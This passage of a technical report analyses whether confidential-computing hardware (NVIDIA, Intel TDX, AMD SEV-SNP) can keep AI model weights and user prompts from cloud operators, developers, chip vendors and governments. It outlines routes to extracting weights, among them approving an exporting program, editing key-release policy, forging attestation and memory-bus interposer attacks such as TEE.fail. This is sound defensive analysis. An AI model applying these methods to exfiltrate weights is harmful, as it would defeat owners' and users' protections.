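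The small loss is plausible because serving sends little data between the CPU and GPU. If each token takes four bytes, a prompt of 8,192 tokens is about 33 kilobytes. The weights cross once, when the server starts, and then stay in the GPU's memory. NVIDIA attributes most of the remaining loss to the extra steps needed to submit each piece of work securely, which matter more when the pieces are small. The model is too large for one B300, so the result should include the overhead of encrypting the links between GPUs.

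The test measured steady running, so it leaves out the time needed to load the model. NVIDIA says it also recorded the delay before the first token of an answer, but its published table has no figures for that. Because both runs used a virtual machine, the comparison excludes any cost of moving from a bare-metal server to a virtual machine. The software also included several recent fixes that NVIDIA says speed up confidential mode, and a developer with its own serving software would have to make similar changes. For these reasons, and because NVIDIA sells the product, a developer should repeat the comparison with its own model before budgeting for 1,000 servers.

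### Why training is harder

Training on several GPUs with earlier hardware had much larger overheads, mainly because training moves far more data. When a developer trains several copies of the model in parallel on different text, the copies have to combine their gradients after each step. A full set of 16-bit gradients is 2 TB, more than fifty million times the size of a long prompt and its answer.

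Gu and colleagues could attach only one confidential H100 to each virtual machine, because NVIDIA had not yet enabled more. Data sent between two such GPUs had to leave one protected domain and enter another. Blackwell's encrypted NVLink removes this problem within a server of eight GPUs. But the example's 16 TB of training state needs at least eleven such servers, and NVLink in these systems doesn't connect servers to each other.

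Ordinary training clusters connect servers using GPUDirect RDMA, which lets a network card read and write GPU memory directly. In August 2025, NVIDIA listed it as incompatible with confidential computing. The two conflict because confidential computing closes the protected region to other devices. Without GPUDirect RDMA, the sending GPU must encrypt the gradients for its virtual machine, which decrypts them and encrypts them again for the network. The receiving side does the same in reverse. Each exchange therefore requires three encryptions and three decryptions that ordinary training does not need.

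A Rubin rack would change the arithmetic. Its 72 GPUs have 288 GB each, or 20.7 TB in total, so the full 16 TB of training state would fit in one protected domain with some room to spare. Speed would then be the constraint. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter for each token, and the example's 10 TB of text is roughly 2.5 trillion tokens:

```
Operations needed    6 × 10^12 × 2.5×10^12  =  1.5×10^25
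Rack's peak speed    72 × 35×10^15          =  2.5×10^18 per second
Time at peak speed   about 6,000,000 seconds, or 69 days
```

That peak is NVIDIA's figure for training with 4-bit numbers. The example uses 16-bit weights and gradients, which GPUs process several times more slowly, and real training runs fall well short of peak speed. Pretraining on a single rack would therefore probably take more than a year. A developer who wanted to finish sooner would use many racks and again have to protect the traffic between them.

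Fine-tuning is a better fit. It needs at most the same 16 TB and usually uses far less text, so a single rack could finish a run in a reasonable time. NVIDIA says the Rubin rack protects training data as well as models, but its published speed test covers only inference, so how much this protection slows training on Rubin remains to be measured.

### TPUs, Trainium and other chips

None of these features or measurements carries over to Google's TPUs or Amazon's Trainium, the accelerators those companies design for themselves. A confidential virtual machine on the CPU does not protect an attached accelerator unless the accelerator has matching features. A developer using either chip would need to know whether it has its own identity key, signs a report of its firmware, blocks the host from accessing its memory and encrypts its links to other chips. A cloud company's general promise that its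 staff can't access customer data does not show that the chip has any of these features.

The developer cannot easily add the missing parts. Before NVIDIA had a product, researchers proposed Graviton, a system that required changes to a GPU's command processor. Gu and colleagues note that its designers could test it only by emulation, because NVIDIA's hardware was closed to them. Other researchers have studied confidential computing on IPUs and NPUs, less common AI chips whose hardware they were generally freer to change.

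Google and Amazon can change their own chips. But when a developer rents a TPU from Google or a Trainium chip from Amazon, the chip designer and the cloud operator are usually the same company, so a single legal order could cover both roles. With NVIDIA hardware in a rented data center, the designer and the operator are normally separate companies.

### Serving only, or training as well

Protecting only the serving machines is easier. Eight-GPU Blackwell servers can already do it for a model of the example's size, with a performance loss of a few percent if NVIDIA's figures are accurate. A cloud company that owns some of the 1,000 servers could then truthfully say that its administrators cannot read the weights. But the developer would still have readable weights on its training cluster and the keys to twenty or more checkpoints, so protecting the servers would not prevent it from giving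 a government a copy.

One remedy, described by Pattern Labs and Anthropic, is to move the finished weights into protected hardware and wipe every other copy. Eight-GPU domains are too small to sustain this, because full fine-tuning needs up to 16 TB and would soon create readable copies outside the domain again. With a rack-sized domain, the developer could fine-tune inside it and would need to wipe the other copies only once. An order that arrived before the wipe could still reach the weights, and researchers would lose most of the tools they use to inspect a model directly.

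Protecting pretraining too would remove the exposure before the wipe, but it would slow training and leave a much larger system to verify. NVIDIA now offers AI labs a version called Confidential Bare Metal, in which the lab runs and verifies the protected machines and the data center's owner stays outside the boundary. The lab would still choose the software that runs inside, and that software can read the weights.

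## Whom protected hardware keeps out, and whom it does not

Protected hardware does not keep out a developer that chooses the software inside it. Descriptions of confidential computing rarely dwell on this, because most of them address companies that rent servers. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, says customers most often ask about protecting their code and data from the cloud operator. Confidential computing does that well, but it offers much less protection against a legal order served on the customer.

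### Three parties that distrust one another

The design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic involves three parties. The model owner, usually the company that trained the model, wants to keep the weights secret from the other two. The user wants to keep prompts and answers secret from the other two. The service provider, usually a cloud company, supplies the machines and wants to assure the others that it cannot read their secrets. Each party treats the other two as attackers, who may control everything outside the TEE, including the host machine, the network and the storage that holds the encrypted weights.

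One company can fill two of these roles. If the developer in the running example owns a data center, it is both model owner and service provider, so hiding the weights from the service provider means hiding them from the developer's own data-center staff.

Apart from the isolation that Pattern Labs and Anthropic suggest for dangerous models, nothing in this scheme keeps the weights from their owner. Academic designs make similar assumptions. *SpliTEE* (2026) has two privacy goals, to keep the weights from the user and to keep the prompt from the provider. *CloakLM* protects weights from other tenants and from people with access to the hardware, but it treats the virtual machine that serves the model as trusted because that machine runs the model provider's own software.

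### Who approves the software and holds the keys

NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* for confidential virtual machines lists what each party controls and what the other parties should keep from it. The table below summarizes the rows most relevant to an order.

| Party | What it controls | What it should not have |
|---|---|---|
| Model provider | The weights, the contents of the virtual machine, the encryption, the policy for releasing the model's key | The customer's infrastructure, stored data and logs |
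| Key-release authority | The list of accepted measurements, the verification rules, the KMS settings | Administration of the host or virtual machine |
| Platform operator | Servers, host firmware, network, storage | Readable weights, model keys, decrypted memory |
| Enterprise customer | Who may use the service, how long to keep data | Readable weights, model keys |

NVIDIA's second version, for confidential containers, also assigns the serving code and the approved measurements to the model provider. In both versions, the model provider defines the approved program and the conditions for releasing the key. The key-release authority has its own row, but the model provider's staff could fill that role, which is to carry out the model provider's policy.

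NVIDIA writes that all the parties are outside the boundary in which the model runs. None of them can look directly into the protected memory, but the model provider still decides what the program inside does with the weights. NVIDIA lists a malicious virtual machine image from the model provider and a compromised key-release administrator among the threats the arrangement does not protect against. A court order carried out by honest staff could have the same effect as either.

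### An order served on the model's owner

Even if the hardware works perfectly and the cloud company can read nothing, a government could order the developer to hand over the weights instead. The developer would have three ways to produce them, and a fourth way to give the government much of what it wants without producing them.

The developer can copy out the weights by approving a new program. An engineer changes the serving program so that it writes the weights to an ordinary disk, and the developer adds the new program's measurement to its approved list. When a server starts the program, the hardware correctly reports the new measurement, the key service finds it on the list and releases the key, and the program decrypts the weights and copies them out without failing any security check. Over a 10-gigabit network link, a single server would take about 13 minutes to export the 1 TB model.

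Anthropic's *Confidential Inference via Trusted Virtual Machines* (2025), a sketch of early research, describes a small trusted loader that decrypts the weights and accepts only programs signed by the company's build server. The signature ensures that several engineers have reviewed the code, which hinders a dishonest engineer but does not hinder a company that is acting under orders.

To keep the developer from using this route, someone it cannot command would have to approve every program and confirm that the compiled file matches the source code. Programs approved earlier would also have to be free of flaws that expose the weights. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker may bring back a retired, vulnerable program if nobody has removed its access to the key. A developer under orders could do the same, and would know the program's flaws better than most attackers.

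Editing the key policy is simpler because it requires no new program. The developer adds a rule that releases the key to an ordinary server or an employee's workstation. Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that whoever can edit the policy can in effect decrypt the model. This route is closed only if the developer cannot change the policy, replace the people who can, or take over the account that runs the key service. Hiring an outside firm to run the service would not be enough if the firm had to follow the developer's instructions.

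The developer may also have a copy of the weights that it made before encrypting them. Anthropic's description of weights that stay encrypted until they reach the loader and never leave it applies only to serving. To rule out an earlier copy, the developer must have destroyed every one or trained the model inside a TEE whose software it could not change alone.

Finally, the developer can run the service as asked, which does not conflict with the hardware's purpose. It would be unable to do so only if someone else decided who may use the model, or if the program rejected certain requests and the developer could not change the program. Anthropic mentions one possible mechanism, a loader that runs a request only if a safety classifier has signed it. But a developer that controls the classifier can also be ordered to loosen it.

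A developer that claims it cannot comply has to show that it has closed all of these routes at the same time. None of them involves breaking the hardware, so a perfect hardware audit would not support the claim.

### The same exercise for users' prompts

A developer stores prompts by default, so it can also hand them over. In a copyright lawsuit brought by the New York Times, a court compelled OpenAI to produce 20 million user chats, according to *Private AI clouds are the future of inference*, a 2025 essay. OpenAI responded that it plans to encrypt conversations on users' devices so that even OpenAI could not access them.

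Confidential computing can bring a developer close to that position. The user's device asks the TEE for an attestation, which includes a newly generated public key. The device checks that the measurement belongs to a program it trusts, encrypts the prompt with that key and sends it. Only the TEE has the matching secret key. Google Cloud offers software that sets up such a session, and the AI company Cohere uses an Intel service to check the attestation, as Cohere's *Confidential Computing Primer* explains. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026) treats the verified virtual machine as an extension of the user's device, so the two form a single party and the provider is outside it.

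Each of the four routes now fails. If the developer approves a program that records prompts, its measurement changes, so the user's device sends it nothing. The developer's key policy governs the key to the weights, so editing it does not reveal the secret key that the TEE made for the prompt. The developer has no earlier copy of the prompt, because it began on the user's device. And running the model for the government produces answers only to the government's own prompts.

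The first of these failures depends on how the device decides which programs to trust. If it accepts anything the developer has signed, the developer can sign a program that records prompts, and an order can require it to. The device needs a list that outsiders can inspect, such as the public log of released software that Apple keeps for Private Cloud Compute. Outsiders also need to know what each program does. *Private AI clouds are the future of inference* quotes an audit of Meta's system by the security firm Trail of Bits, which warned that changing a single instruction could be enough to add a backdoor. The auditors could not rule this out because Meta lacked reproducible builds, which let anyone compile the source code and get exactly the same file. The essay found no private AI service that users could fully verify at the time.

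*Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference* (Kerner, 2026) reports that Cohere plans to publish its full serving software so that auditors can check that it does not log or export data. Someone would still have to check each update. *Improving Safety with Privacy*, by Tetali, who leads OpenAI's privacy infrastructure team, lists software updates among the challenges for such systems. OpenAI was testing its Private Inference service with a few customers in November 2026, but IT之家's *迈出“全民隐私智能”第一步*, a Chinese news report, notes that it had not disclosed the technical design. Outsiders therefore cannot yet tell which programs a customer's device would accept.

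Prompts can also become readable before they reach the protected program. In Anthropic's sketch, a separate server decrypts each request, splits it into tokens and encrypts it again. That server needs equally strong protection, but the sketch omits its design.

Readable prompts may also accumulate through monitoring for misuse. OpenAI and Anthropic have both designed systems that leave these records with business customers. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes automated checks on content that customers store themselves or encrypt with their own keys. OpenAI's staff then see only the category and severity of an alert, except that OpenAI retains images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* describes a similar arrangement,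 with logs in the customer's cloud account under the customer's keys. Ordinary users do not get the same terms. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Revises Enterprise Data Retention Policy After Customer Pushback* reports that Anthropic's earlier retention policy still applies to non-enterprise subscribers who use its Mythos-class models.

### Why the answers differ

While the model is answering, the weights and the prompt are both in plaintext inside the same TEE. Someone checked the TEE's attestation before releasing each of them to it. Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that attestation has to be mutual when a proprietary model processes private data, which means that the developer makes this check for the weights and the user makes it for the prompt.

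Confidential computing lets whoever makes the check decide which programs can read a secret, but it does not limit which programs they approve. An order to disclose the secret can therefore succeed if it is addressed to that party, while the hardware can defeat an order addressed to anyone else. The developer approves the programs that can read the weights, but not those that can read the prompts, so an order to the developer can succeed for the weights and the hardware can defeat one for the prompts.

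Once the answer has arrived, the TEE can erase its copy of the prompt and the key that protected it, because nobody needs either any longer. The developer, however, must keep some way of obtaining the key to the weights for as long as it offers the model.

### Who receives the order

The table assumes working hardware, a key service outside the cloud operator's control, and prompts protected in the way just described.

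| Order served on | Weights | Prompts and answers |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud operator | Encrypted files without the key | Ciphertext, with the times and sizes of requests |
| Model owner | The weights, by any route it has not closed | Nothing readable from past sessions, but possibly a change to the software for future ones |
| User | Only the model's answers | Whatever the user has kept |

The top row is the case vendors usually have in mind. AWS's *Clarifying Lawful Overseas Use of Data (CLOUD) Act* states that the company can respond to legal requests only where it has the technical ability, and that it tries to redirect requests about business customers to the customers themselves. It also cites 2017 guidance from the US Department of Justice, which advises prosecutors to seek data from the business that owns it instead of its cloud provider, unless there are special circumstances. If the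 weights are on AWS, the hardware and the guidance both make the order more likely to go to the developer, the only party able to comply.

AWS adds that since it began reporting the figure in 2020, it has not given the US government any content that business or government customers stored outside the United States. The figure does not cover content stored inside the country, where an American developer would probably keep many of its servers.

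Whether protected hardware keeps the operator out also depends on the design. Anthropic's 2025 sketch relies on cloud providers for physical security and for the hypervisor, because not all accelerators fully supported confidential computing. Under that design, an order to the cloud company might work. In a guest post for the cloud software foundation CNCF (2023), the author objects more broadly that the root of trust is the operator itself in AWS's system and the chipmaker AMD in Azure's. The author doubts that either company would refuse an American order. The chip vendor is in effect a fourth party, which the table omits.

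Leaving the monitoring logs with business customers also changes the bottom row. A bank that stores the logs in its own cloud account gains privacy from the AI developer, but a government can now order the bank to hand them over.

### An owner that becomes a tenant

A developer might object that it need not be the only party that approves programs. Anthropic writes that it is exploring arrangements in which other parties validate the trusted code and run independent key servers. Suppose that, in the running example, an outside reviewer had to approve every program and a separate organisation held the key and could refuse to release it. If the developer submitted a program that exports the weights, the reviewer would reject it and the other organisation would withhold the key. The developer could still use the model but could not export its weights.

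This is the strongest case for using protected hardware against compulsion, and parts of it look practical. Reproducible builds would let the reviewer confirm that the approved file matches the source code. Pattern Labs and Anthropic expect that a well-designed loader could serve many models and rarely need changes. In Anthropic's design, most of the serving software stays outside the trusted part, where engineers can update it without weakening the protection. The reviewer would need to examine only the loader and the programs it accepts.

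But the outsiders would need a real right to refuse the developer, and a government that could compel the developer must not be able to compel all of them too. Outside approval also would not protect copies that the developer made earlier, and it would stop an order to run the model only if the outsiders controlled use as well as export.

Under this arrangement, the developer could not fix an urgent flaw in the loader without the reviewer, and it could lose the model if the key holder failed. It would therefore want an emergency override, which a government could order it to use. Each new method of fine-tuning or inspecting the model would also need a program with access to the weights, and the reviewer would have to check each program for ways to export them. The arrangement is therefore much better suited to a model that seldom changes than to one that researchers retrain every month.

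## Relying on the chip vendor: attestation keys and physical attacks

Outside reviewers and independent key holders can refuse to release the weights to an unapproved program, but they know which program a server is running only from its attestation. The attestation depends on a secret that the chip vendor put into the chip at the factory. Anyone who extracts that secret, or gets the vendor to certify a false one, can make an ordinary computer pass for a protected server. The key holder would then send that computer the key to the weights, believing it was protected.

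A government might get this far by ordering the vendor to help. It might also physically attack one of the machines without the vendor's help, as researchers did several times in 2025.

### From the fuses to a verdict

Before a server gets the key to the weights, its NVIDIA GPUs and its Intel or AMD CPU must attest. The key service first sends a nonce, a random number that each chip includes in its signed report, so that nobody can pass off an old report as new.

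The certificates that authenticate a GPU's attestation report chain up to NVIDIA's root certificate, and NVIDIA also supplies the expected measurements. *EnclaveX* (2026), a design for confidential AI, describes how the verifier of a Hopper GPU reads the driver and firmware versions in the report and asks NVIDIA for the matching reference files, which list the expected values. NVIDIA runs one online service that provides these files, another for checking whether it has revoked a certificate, and a third that performs the whole verification and returns the result.

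A GPU can fail this check without any tampering. NVIDIA repaired faulty memory on some Hopper GPUs by permanently changing fuses, which also changed the GPUs' measurements. Drivers older than version r550.127.05 did not recognise the change, so genuine GPUs failed attestation. In practice, a GPU counts as genuine if NVIDIA's current software and files accept its measurements.

CENSUS's *Challenging the Boundaries of Confidential Computing for AI* (2025) describes the same steps for Intel's TDX, which the security firm tested on Google Cloud together with an H100. Intel fuses two root keys into each processor and keeps a copy of one in its own hardware security module. A virtual machine cannot sign a report that outsiders can verify, so it passes a local report to an Intel-signed program, the quoting enclave. The enclave signs the report with an attestation key to produce a "quote". The processor's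 certification key authenticates the attestation key, and Intel's root certificate authenticates the certification key.

*AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes AMD's chain, which is shorter. A small security processor on the chip both measures the virtual machine at startup and signs the report. It derives the signing key from the fused secrets and the firmware's version numbers, so each firmware update produces a new key that needs a new certificate from AMD. Cloud companies that do not want customers to identify individual chips can instead use a key derived from a seed that AMD keeps for each company.

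| | NVIDIA | Intel (TDX) | AMD (SEV-SNP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret in the fuses | Private identity key | Two root keys, one of which Intel also keeps | Secrets from which the chip derives its signing keys |
| What signs the report | Attestation key | Attestation key | Key for one chip and firmware version, or a cloud company's key |
| Standard for the vendor's firmware | NVIDIA's reference files | Intel's status for each version | Minimum version that the verifier sets |
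| News of revoked keys | Online status service | Downloadable lists | Downloadable lists |
| Verdict service | Optional | Optional | The verifier does the check itself |

### What the developer can check for itself

A developer can do most of this verification on its own computers. It can verify the signature, follow the certificates to the root, compare the nonce, and check that the measurement of the virtual machine belongs to a program it has built. CENSUS checked Intel's quotes both by sending them to Intel's verdict service and by downloading the certificates and verifying the quotes itself. The second method took more effort but left one fewer party to trust. During the tests, CENSUS also found a bug in Intel's service, which it reported as an example of why customers should compare the verdict with the original quote. Asad and colleagues recommend keeping a copy of AMD's root certificate,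 because someone who controls the network could substitute a false one during a download.

The developer in the running example could store the certificates for its 8,000 GPUs and at least 1,000 CPUs, along with the reference files, and then run for months without contacting a vendor. It would need to contact a vendor again to add a new chip, accept new firmware, or learn which keys the vendor had revoked.

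The developer cannot verify what the vendor's own firmware does. CENSUS rebuilt Intel's quoting enclave from its source code and got a matching hash. It could not do the same for the TDX module, the Intel software that isolates virtual machines from the host, because Intel provided no way to reproduce it. The quote contains a measurement of the module, but an outsider can only compare it with the value that Intel or the cloud company says is correct. Gu and colleagues had the same difficulty with NVIDIA's firmware. For these parts, attestation shows that the vendor's software is running, but the developer has to trust the vendor that it is safe.

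### What an order to the vendor could produce

If a government ordered a CPU vendor to certify a key that exists only in a file on the government's computer, the government could use that key to sign a report containing any measurement, including the one for the developer's approved serving program. The key service would find a valid signature that leads to the vendor's root and release the model's decryption key to an unprotected machine. The government would still need the encrypted model file, which it could order the developer or the cloud company to hand over.

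The server's GPUs might not prevent this, because the false machine could forward the key service's nonce to a genuine GPU elsewhere and return that GPU's valid report. An order to the CPU vendor might therefore be enough without NVIDIA's help. An order to NVIDIA alone looks harder to use, because the false GPU would have to imitate a real one well enough for the driver to send it the weights.

The developer could record the identity of every chip it installs and release the key only to chips on that list, which would exclude a newly invented device. It would also have to reject reports signed with AMD's key for cloud companies, because the certificates for those reports do not identify the chip. But a vendor may be able to copy a chip that is on the list. CENSUS concluded that Intel can derive a processor's private certification key and so could re-sign a tampered quote without breaking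 the chain of certificates.

It is less clear whether AMD can do the same. Asad and colleagues write that only the secrets fused into a chip can produce its signing keys. But AMD's online service supplies a certificate when given a chip's identifier and a set of version numbers. AMD must therefore already know the public half of each key, which suggests that it keeps the secrets or has calculated the keys from them.

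A government could also ask for **signed firmware that weakens the isolation**. NVIDIA's GPUs run only firmware that NVIDIA has signed, so only NVIDIA can provide it. The new firmware would have a new measurement, but a verifier that relies on NVIDIA's reference files would accept it once NVIDIA added that measurement to them. A developer that approves each measurement itself could refuse, but it would have to decide without being able to read the new firmware, and the old firmware may have publicly known flaws. On AMD's chips the change might be harder to detect, because the attestation report identifies AMD's own firmware by version numbers. If AMD signed a second image with the same numbers, a remote verifier probably couldn't tell the two apart.

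The least conspicuous request would be for **silence about a flaw**. A vendor that learns of a serious flaw would normally publish a fix and mark the old version as out of date. If it delayed, every verifier that relied on it would keep accepting vulnerable machines. Long delays have happened without any order. Unmitigated Risk, a security blog, lists research from 2022 that found vulnerable Intel platforms still rated as trusted months after disclosure. Such a delay could be very useful to anyone who knew of the flaw. Asad and colleagues report that in 2026 two researchers, Shen and Qin, used only software to extract the root secret from first-generation SEV-SNP processors, which let them forge reports for any firmware version on those chips. AMD has patched the flaw that the attack started from, but someone who had known of it earlier would not have needed a false certificate to forge reports.

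The risks above concern what vendors could do. CENSUS describes Intel's ability to re-sign quotes as a design weakness and calls its use malicious and unlikely, but does not report that anyone has used it. The timeline in Unmitigated Risk, which runs to March 2026, lists attacks by researchers but no government order to a chip vendor. That is weak evidence either way, because such an order could come with a secrecy clause. A vendor would also have reasons to fight an order. Its confidential-computing business depends on customers trusting its certificates, and a false report might stay in the developer's logs as signed proof of what the vendor had done.

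### WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail

A CPU keeps most of its data in memory modules on the motherboard, and someone who opens the server can reach the connections between the CPU and these modules. TDX and SEV-SNP encrypt the data that passes over them, but deterministically, so the same data written to the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An observer who cannot decrypt anything can still recognise when a value repeats, and can sometimes work out the value from this.

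Three attacks in 2025 used an interposer, a device that sits between the processor and a memory module. According to Intel's security announcement *TEE.fail* (2025), two of these attacks, WireTap and Battering RAM, worked against SGX, Intel's older protection for individual programs, on third-generation Xeon servers with DDR4 memory. WireTap only watches the memory traffic and builds a dictionary that matches ciphertext to plaintext. Battering RAM, described as "low-cost" in its paper's title, also interferes with memory addresses so that two addresses lead to the same memory location.

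In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended WireTap's method to DDR5, the memory in current servers. They put the cost of their equipment at under $1,000, using parts from second-hand marketplaces, compared with about $170,000 in earlier work. The attacker also needs physical access to the server and control of its host operating system.

Chuang and colleagues extracted the processor's certification key from Intel machines that Intel rated fully up to date. A few months earlier, CENSUS had described this key as accessible only to Intel. With it, they could sign any quote on any computer. They then passed the GPU check by presenting an NVIDIA attestation from a different computer as their own, and ran GPU work with no protection. They did not need to break the GPU, because its genuine report did not tie it to a particular virtual machine.

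The results for AMD were narrower. Chuang and colleagues attacked a Zen 5 server that used ciphertext hiding, a feature that stops the host's software from reading encrypted memory, and extracted signing keys from a program inside a confidential virtual machine. According to Unmitigated Risk, the attack also extracted AMD's attestation keys, but the researchers claim this only for Intel in their own summary. The Hacker News (2025) quotes them as obtaining attestation keys "in some cases". AMD's attestation key belongs to a separate security processor, so extracting keys from a virtual machine does not by itself allow anyone to forge AMD's attestation reports.

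Secret Network, a blockchain system and another of the targets, resembles a model served on many machines because all its servers share a single master key, which they keep inside SGX. Chuang and colleagues extracted a private key from one server and used it to get the master key for the whole network, without forging any attestation. The developer in the running example has 1,000 servers that all need the key to the same weights, so breaking into one would be enough to get that key.

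### What the vendors have fixed

Intel replied that it still considers such attacks out of scope. It also told Chuang and colleagues that it could not change the memory encryption on existing CPUs with an update. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says that the company plans no mitigation because SEV-SNP does not cover physical attacks.

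NVIDIA's position is more awkward. Two months before TEE.fail was disclosed, Nertney and Mandakolathur listed preventing interposers on DDR memory from leaking data as a goal, while excluding "sophisticated physical attacks". But NVIDIA leaves protecting the virtual machine's memory to the CPU vendors, who exclude interposers. None of the three vendors therefore promises protection against this attack.

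AMD has fixed a related problem. Its firmware now checks at start-up whether two memory addresses lead to the same memory location and includes the result in the attestation. Asad and colleagues describe this as a response to BadRAM, an earlier attack. The check does nothing against a device that only listens, and it would probably miss one that starts interfering afterwards.

Some designers have tried to tie the GPU to its virtual machine. *Decentralized Compute on Untrusted Hardware Using Intel TDX and Encrypted CVMs* (2026) describes a system that places the GPU's report inside the Intel quote, so that one signature covers both. Intel and NVIDIA also offer a joint service that checks the two together, although CENSUS could not get it to work on Google Cloud in April 2025. Combining the reports prevents someone from attaching a borrowed GPU report to a genuine quote, but it would not have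 stopped TEE.fail, because an attacker with Intel's certification key can put a borrowed report inside a forged quote.

The secrets in the fuses may also be exposed while the chips are still in use. According to CENSUS, Intel encrypts the root keys in its processors' fuses with one key shared by all processors of the same design. Unmitigated Risk reports that in March 2026 the researcher Mark Ermolov extracted such a key from Gemini Lake, a low-power Intel chip for consumer devices. Nobody had demonstrated the attack on a current server chip, but an update cannot replace a fused key.

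### When the attacker owns the building

Vendors have a reasonable case for excluding physical attacks in a public cloud. Customers never touch the servers, and a cloud company that opened the machines to steal from its customers would risk its whole business. But Asad and colleagues point out that this still requires some trust in the cloud company. SEV-SNP treats the company as an attacker when it runs the hypervisor, but assumes it will not tamper with the hardware.

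That assumption fails for a developer under a legal order. If the developer owns the data centre, its technicians can open the servers and its administrators control the host operating system, which gives it both kinds of access that TEE.fail requires. An agency that took over the building would have the same access. Either could work openly and take its time, and could ruin several servers and still have hundreds left. Renting the servers would not help much if the same government could order the cloud company to carry out the attack.

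A developer that claims it cannot reach its weights would therefore have to explain why it could not repeat a published attack with $1,000 of equipment. It could point to the rare skill that the work probably requires for now, though Chuang and colleagues describe it as within reach of hobbyists. It could also point out that the attacks reached the CPU's memory and not the GPU's, but the key to the weights passes through the CPU. A developer with AMD servers has a somewhat better answer, since TEE.fail did not produce a forged AMD report. It would still have to protect the weight key inside the virtual machine, where Chuang and colleagues extracted other keys.

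### Enclosures and better encryption

The most direct remedy would be to stop people from reaching the memory, as hardware security modules have done for decades. Unmitigated Risk cites IBM's 4758, on sale since the late 1990s. It ran ordinary programs inside a protective case and erased its keys if anyone opened the case, drilled into it or exposed it to extreme temperatures.

An enclosure for eight GPUs would be much harder to build and run. It would have to let out kilowatts of heat and let in power and network cables without leaving a path to the memory. Replacing a failed part would trigger the erasure, and the server would then need to get the key to the weights from somewhere else again. The developer would also have to be unable to switch off the sensors, so the enclosure's maker would become another company that a government could order to help. RAND described a similar device for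 its highest security level but knew of no example. Such an enclosure might be practical for a few machines that hold the key, but less so for 1,000 that use it.

Better memory encryption would allow the servers to stay as they are. Chuang and colleagues note that SGX on older consumer processors used non-deterministic encryption but could protect only 512 MB. Intel gave up non-deterministic encryption to protect up to 1 TB on servers. They write that combining it with the larger capacity will take further research, and any solution would need new processors. Better encryption would stop an attacker from reading repeated values but would make no difference to an order served on the vendor.

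### Several roots and location checks

Requiring signatures from several vendors would not by itself protect the weights from such an order. A server with an Intel CPU and NVIDIA GPUs already has two signatures, and TEE.fail needed to forge only one. Each chip handles the weights in plaintext, so both must be genuine for the weights to be safe. An additional root helps only if it covers the whole machine. For instance, an independent organisation could inspect each server at installation, record its chips and fit a security chip with its own key. The key service would release nothing without that chip, so a vendor's false certificate would not be enough. The three big vendors are all American, so the additional root would also have to belong to someone outside US jurisdiction.

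Chuang and colleagues report that after TEE.fail, several blockchain projects began to check that a server was in a known cloud data centre, or to accept only listed CPUs. Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025), in *Proof of Cloud*, link a virtual machine's attestation to evidence from a security chip on the cloud company's server. This prevents an attacker from combining valid attestations from different machines to make a machine elsewhere appear to be in the cloud company's data centre. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) proposes using timing measurements to recognise a GPU and its place in the network, without any vendor's key. That would be a useful independent check against a false certificate, but it does not show whether the GPU's memory is protected.

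These checks would catch a false server in a government laboratory, but they would not catch the developer tampering with its own servers, which are already in the approved location. A location check depends on whoever guards the location, so it helps against compulsion only if someone other than the developer has custody of the machines. The developer could place its servers with a company in another country, list their chips, and set the key service to refuse every other location. The developer's own government would then need that company's cooperation to open a server, although the government of the country hosting the servers would not.

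## Controlling who can release the key to the weights

A key service can be configured to refuse to release the key to any server outside an approved building. But if one employee can change that configuration, an order to the employer can be enough to expose the weights without anyone opening a server. A developer that wants to be unable to comply with such an order therefore has to give up sole control of the configuration. It can divide control among several holders, and the choice of holders matters more than the cryptography.

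### Envelope encryption

In envelope encryption, the developer encrypts the model file with a random 32-byte number, the data encryption key (DEK). It then encrypts the DEK with another key, the key encryption key (KEK), which stays inside a key management service (KMS). The encrypted DEK, or wrapped key, can sit beside the model file in ordinary storage because nobody can use it without the KEK.

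Because the KEK encrypts only the DEKs, the KMS handles 32 bytes instead of a terabyte. The developer in the running example can give each of its twenty checkpoints a separate DEK. To replace the KEK, it only has to rewrap twenty short keys instead of re-encrypting 240 TB.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic point out that a good KMS never reveals its keys and performs only a few operations with them, such as decryption. To read the model, a person then needs permission under the KMS's policy instead of knowledge of a key.

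The DEK does leave the KMS. Anyone who gets it and has the encrypted file can decrypt that file, whatever the developer later does to the KEK.

### From a server's request to a readable model

When one of the 1,000 servers starts, it has the encrypted model and the wrapped DEK. The exchange below follows the reference design by Pattern Labs and Anthropic and adds the nonce from the previous section.

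1. The program in the TEE opens an encrypted connection to the KMS. The server's untrusted host software carries the traffic but cannot read it.
2. The KMS sends a nonce.
3. The program generates a fresh pair of keys and keeps the secret one in protected memory. The hardware signs an attestation that contains the program's measurement, the nonce and the fresh public key.
4. The program sends the attestation and the wrapped DEK to the KMS.
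5. The KMS checks the signature and the nonce, then compares the measurement with its policy. The policy may set other conditions, such as a list of approved chips. If any check fails, the KMS returns nothing.
6. If every check succeeds, the KMS unwraps the DEK, encrypts it with the fresh public key and sends it back.
7. The program decrypts the DEK with its fresh secret key and uses the DEK to decrypt the weights.

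The attestation has to include the public key because the host could otherwise substitute its own and receive a DEK it could read. Since the attestation is signed, changing the key would invalidate the signature.

Red Hat describes a simpler variant in which the TEE receives the model provider's private decryption key itself. If the provider used the same private key for several models, a TEE that received it could decrypt all of them.

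No human takes part in any of these steps. If each server restarts once a month, the KMS answers about 33 requests a day. Any restriction on the developer has to be in the policy that the KMS applies in step 5. The KMS cannot distinguish a routine change to that policy from one made under a court order.

### Where the key service runs

Pattern Labs and Anthropic consider three places for the KMS. The most convenient is the cloud company's own service, which runs under the developer's account and may already be able to check attestations. In their example of how this can fail, an attacker takes over the developer's administrator account at AWS, finds the encrypted weights in a storage bucket and identifies the key that protects them. He then edits the key's policy to give himself access and asks the KMS to decrypt, without having to attack a TEE.

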